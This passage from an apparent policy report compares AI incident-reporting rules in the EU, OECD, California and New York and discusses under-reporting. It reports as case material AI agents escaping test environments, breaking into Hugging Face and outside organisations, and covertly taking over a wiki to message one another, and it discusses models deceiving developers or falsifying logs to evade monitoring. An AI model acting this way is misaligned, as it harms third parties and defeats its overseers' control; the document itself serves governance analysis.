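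Arnold and Llerena find similar doubts about whether the incident was reportable under US state laws, which list different triggers. They would base reporting on what can be learned about risk from an event. Unexpected behaviour, advanced cyber or biological capabilities and security failures could then all qualify even if they caused no harm, including an escape. Their approach would also give companies more to interpret, a difficulty Ortega raises about the OECD wording.

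### Whether the Act covers models under test

A more basic objection is that the reporting duty may not apply to research and testing at all. The Chinese news site Huxiu sets out the textual argument in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they place them on the market, and it defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. A model that a company never releases would then fall outside the duties in Article 55, including the duty to report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it had never released.

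Three replies are available, of unequal strength:

- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If it was on the EU market by July, OpenAI already had reporting duties for that model, whatever the status of the other one. This is the best reply, but it would not help in a case that involved only unreleased models.
- The Code commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that testing counts. A company could answer that the Code applies only to models that the Act covers.
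- The Act's general exemption for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents certainly reached the real world. But the phrase more naturally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test closed.

The text seems to favour exempting a model that no one outside the company can use, but the reason for the exemption does not support this. The exemption lets researchers experiment without the burdens of product regulation, and that reason loses most of its force once a model breaks into someone else's computers during an experiment. The gap is also likely to matter more over time. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and these are the models regulators know least about.

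### The Commission's response

The Commission has been looking into a second case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing at Anthropic and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information. The office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

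Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

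Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. To bring a case on those grounds, the Commission would not have to show that any of the four harms had occurred, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption. The proceedings might therefore settle whether the Act covers models being tested but leave open what counts as a serious incident.

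### The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over

In another case, it is unclear whether any harm occurred. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts and used it to message one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. A spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the takeover on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning its models had acted in ways nobody intended.

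Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. Under the OECD definitions, the takeover is an AI hazard if more harm could plausibly have followed, or an AI incident if it damaged the site. The EU's five-day deadline would apply if an unauthorised takeover of a website counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it doesn't, no deadline in the Code clearly fits. OpenAI may therefore have reported more than it had to, though neither the company nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to meet.

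A Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

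In the wiki case, outside researchers discovered the takeover, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. The Code's deadlines run from the day a company learns of its model's involvement, so no change to the definition would make them start while the company is unaware.

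## Under-reporting and mismatched rules across jurisdictions

Regulators learn of an incident through mandatory reporting only if the company notices it, recognises it as reportable and files a report. Any of these steps can fail, so regulators probably hear of fewer events than their definitions cover. Jurisdictions also require companies to report different events, which makes the reports hard to combine.

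### Why a company may stay silent

A company cannot report harm it does not see. If a chatbot explains to someone how to make a poison, the developer may find the conversation in its logs but does not see what that person does next. A hospital may treat the victim without learning that a chatbot was involved. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They add that developers, who see most of the early signs, have the least incentive to report them.

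Automated monitoring only partly solves under-reporting. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They expect some diffuse harms to be discovered only if the affected people complain.

A company that notices an incident decides for itself whether the incident meets the threshold, and vague thresholds make it easier to decide that it does not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had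 identified.

Precise exemptions can also lead to under-reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting rules, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The last obstacle to reporting is cost. Suppose a company expects to pay €5 million in damages if it reports an incident. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it pays the same damages plus a €15 million fine. Silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above one in four. A higher fine lowers that threshold, but a fine has little effect if outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident.

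### Making reports safer to file

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should reassure a company that the AI Office will not treat filing a report as a confession, but it offers much less protection for the report's contents. A useful report explains which safeguard failed, which may give a regulator what it needs to open a case. The code is also voluntary and cannot stop a court from considering the same facts in a lawsuit.

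In US aviation, pilots and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed the system over to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The model has not worked everywhere. The US railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may behave more like the railroads, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Unions also help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost none.

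Anonymous reporting helps individuals more than companies. Employees often keep quiet for fear of reprisals, and some still fear them even when they can report anonymously. But investigators cannot easily question an anonymous source, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

Mandatory reporting has a better record of producing reports. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. That figure doesn't measure what share of incidents is reported. Stronger evidence comes from cybersecurity, where mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

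Wei and Heim conclude that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible often require opposite designs, so a government that wants to do both may need separate systems. The EU uses one reporting duty for both, and the no-admission clause only partly resolves the conflict.

### Sources other than the company

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes three ways to report AI incidents in the United States, because companies may miss or withhold them. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and citizens, journalists and watchdogs could use an accessible public channel. All reports would go to an independent outside body, and a separate agency would investigate the significant ones. CSET bases the proposal partly on healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that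 analysts could not compare.

Using several sources seems right, because an injured user may know things that the developer does not. But people may not use a public channel. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products. Of those who reported them, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Many complaints about AI would therefore reach the company first, and the regulator would again depend on the company to pass them on.

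The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a related case in 2024. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argues that the UK government lacks a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and may learn of new harms from the news. The paper recommends three steps:

- a system for reporting failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly withdrawn benefits;
- a review by regulators and experts of where the worst gaps are;
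- staff to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

This criticism concerns a gap in UK regulation, not the EU or OECD wording. Shaffer Shane counts the EU among supporters of incident reporting.

The gap was still largely open in mid-2026. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 44 UK provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in the four areas they studied. Only two concern serious incident reporting, and neither puts a binding duty on a model developer.

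### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, uses the term "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, which means a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a route such as weapons assistance or an autonomous cyberattack;
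- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Unlike the EU definition and the OECD's definition of an "AI incident", the deception clause does not require harm. However, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A coding agent that hides a failed software test from its developer might not meet the second condition. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it may never start if a model deceives its developer successfully.

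California's SB 53 covers far fewer ordinary harms than the EU AI Act does. If a chatbot's advice leads one user to suicide, the EU definition could cover the death as an indirect result. Under SB 53, the developer would almost certainly not have to report it, because nobody breached the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

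California's law is clearer than the EU's on unreleased models. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must report incidents, whether or not they release the model, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

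New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to much higher levels of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition. New York's deadline is shorter than California's. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers have 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot extend the deadline by putting off deciding whether an incident occurred.

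SB 53 also protects employees who report wrongdoing, which the RAISE Act does not, and the RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that private individuals cannot sue under it. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

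| | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an event without harm be reportable? | Doubtful | Yes, some deception of the developer | Yes, same definition |
| Is one death enough? | Yes | Only after a weights breach or loss of control | Same definition |
| Normal deadline | None in days in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

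### One break-in under three tests

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how far the OECD and EU definitions differ. It was probably an AI incident under the OECD definitions, but it was doubtful whether it counted as a serious incident under the EU AI Act.

The hack clearly did not meet the first three of California's reporting triggers, since nobody died or was injured and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. Whether it met the deception clause is less clear. The clause has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which may not apply because OpenAI was testing cyber skills. But software that breaks out of a test environment through a technical flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, and it is debatable whether the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the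 first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

If the agents had also falsified logs to hide the break-in from OpenAI's monitors, the event could have become reportable in California. Little would change under the EU and OECD definitions, because the harm would be the same. The Californian test depends partly on how the model behaved, while the other two depend on what happened to the victims. Neither approach is clearly better, because a test based on behaviour can give warning before anyone is hurt but misses most harm from models that deceive nobody.

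OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China

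Outside the EU, the main problem is that no provider has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs someone to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They mapped rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, using the OECD definition of a serious AI incident as their trigger test. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, have no provisions on serious incident reporting. The others have 27 in total, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report.

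Some governments collect reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Existing channels are quick to adapt, but an AI failure that involves no cyberattack, data breach or suspicious payment may trigger no report, however serious it is.

It is easy to overstate what a country requires, and South Korea is an example. The published version of Wei and Heim (2026) lists it among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues find no reporting channel in its AI law, only voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Under those guidelines, companies should report even a concern that an incident may occur, which goes further than the EU rules on this point.

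India also plans a national incident database that people can report to without threat of penalty. That may encourage candour, but the aviation and railroad schemes suggest that the database will work only if companies see a benefit in taking part.

### A common test or a common form

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event would lead to immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They also group incidents that share a root cause, so that thousands of small harms can count together.

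Of ten cases tested against the criteria, five qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. One of the five was the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The case would have looked much less severe if each image had been judged separately.

The results also show that the criteria, which are meant to catch catastrophic risks before harm occurs, could miss some of them. The first test is whether AI was a cause, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin failed it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. AI's role will often be unconfirmed early in an investigation. The sample is also small, and other assessors might judge the cases differently.

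A common reporting form is a more modest aim than common rules, because governments can adopt it without changing what they require companies to report. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident rather than its narrower definition of a serious incident, and that the OECD intends it as a global benchmark.

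The existing forms serve different purposes. The OECD's criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task, so that analysts can compare incidents across sectors. EU reports focus on the likely causal link and on corrective measures, because an authority has to act on them. CSET's 2025 list covers the mechanism of failure and the safeguards in place in more detail, and it includes near misses. California requires only four items on its form: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

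Shared fields would help most when several authorities receive reports of the same event, because the authorities could match the records and the company would not have to describe the event anew for each one. They would also help researchers compare causes. But a shared form would not change which incidents companies must report. If one country collects reports only of catastrophes and another collects reports of every case of large-scale wrongful loan refusals, the second will appear to have far more dangerous AI even if both use the same form.

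To reduce overlapping duties, California can let developers comply by following federal rules that are equivalent or stricter, even if those rules do not require a report to the state. This option does not cover foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count.

### What press reports can count

Official reports will remain mostly confidential. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year. Researchers will therefore still rely on databases built from news coverage, such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

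In 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or about 1.7 incidents for every hazard. Evidence from other industries suggests that hazards actually outnumber incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, which is more than four harmless incidents for each harmful one. The categories are not identical, since the OECD also counts unsafe conditions as hazards, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that journalists seldom hear about failures that someone caught in time.

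Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a count can rise because press attention grows, more people use AI, or AI causes more harm per use. News databases also tend to contain more sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow, diffuse harm.

Incident counts also depend on what each entry covers. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries describe one person and others a pattern across many users, so the researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. The total for 2025 depends heavily on what companies and others chose to disclose, so the difference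 between the two years does not measure how much more dangerous chatbots became.

Press reports are better evidence that a kind of harm exists than of how common it is. They set a minimum for how often it has occurred, and they can reveal incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet. To estimate how common a harm is, researchers would also need to know how many people were exposed to it, and for most AI systems only the companies have that information.
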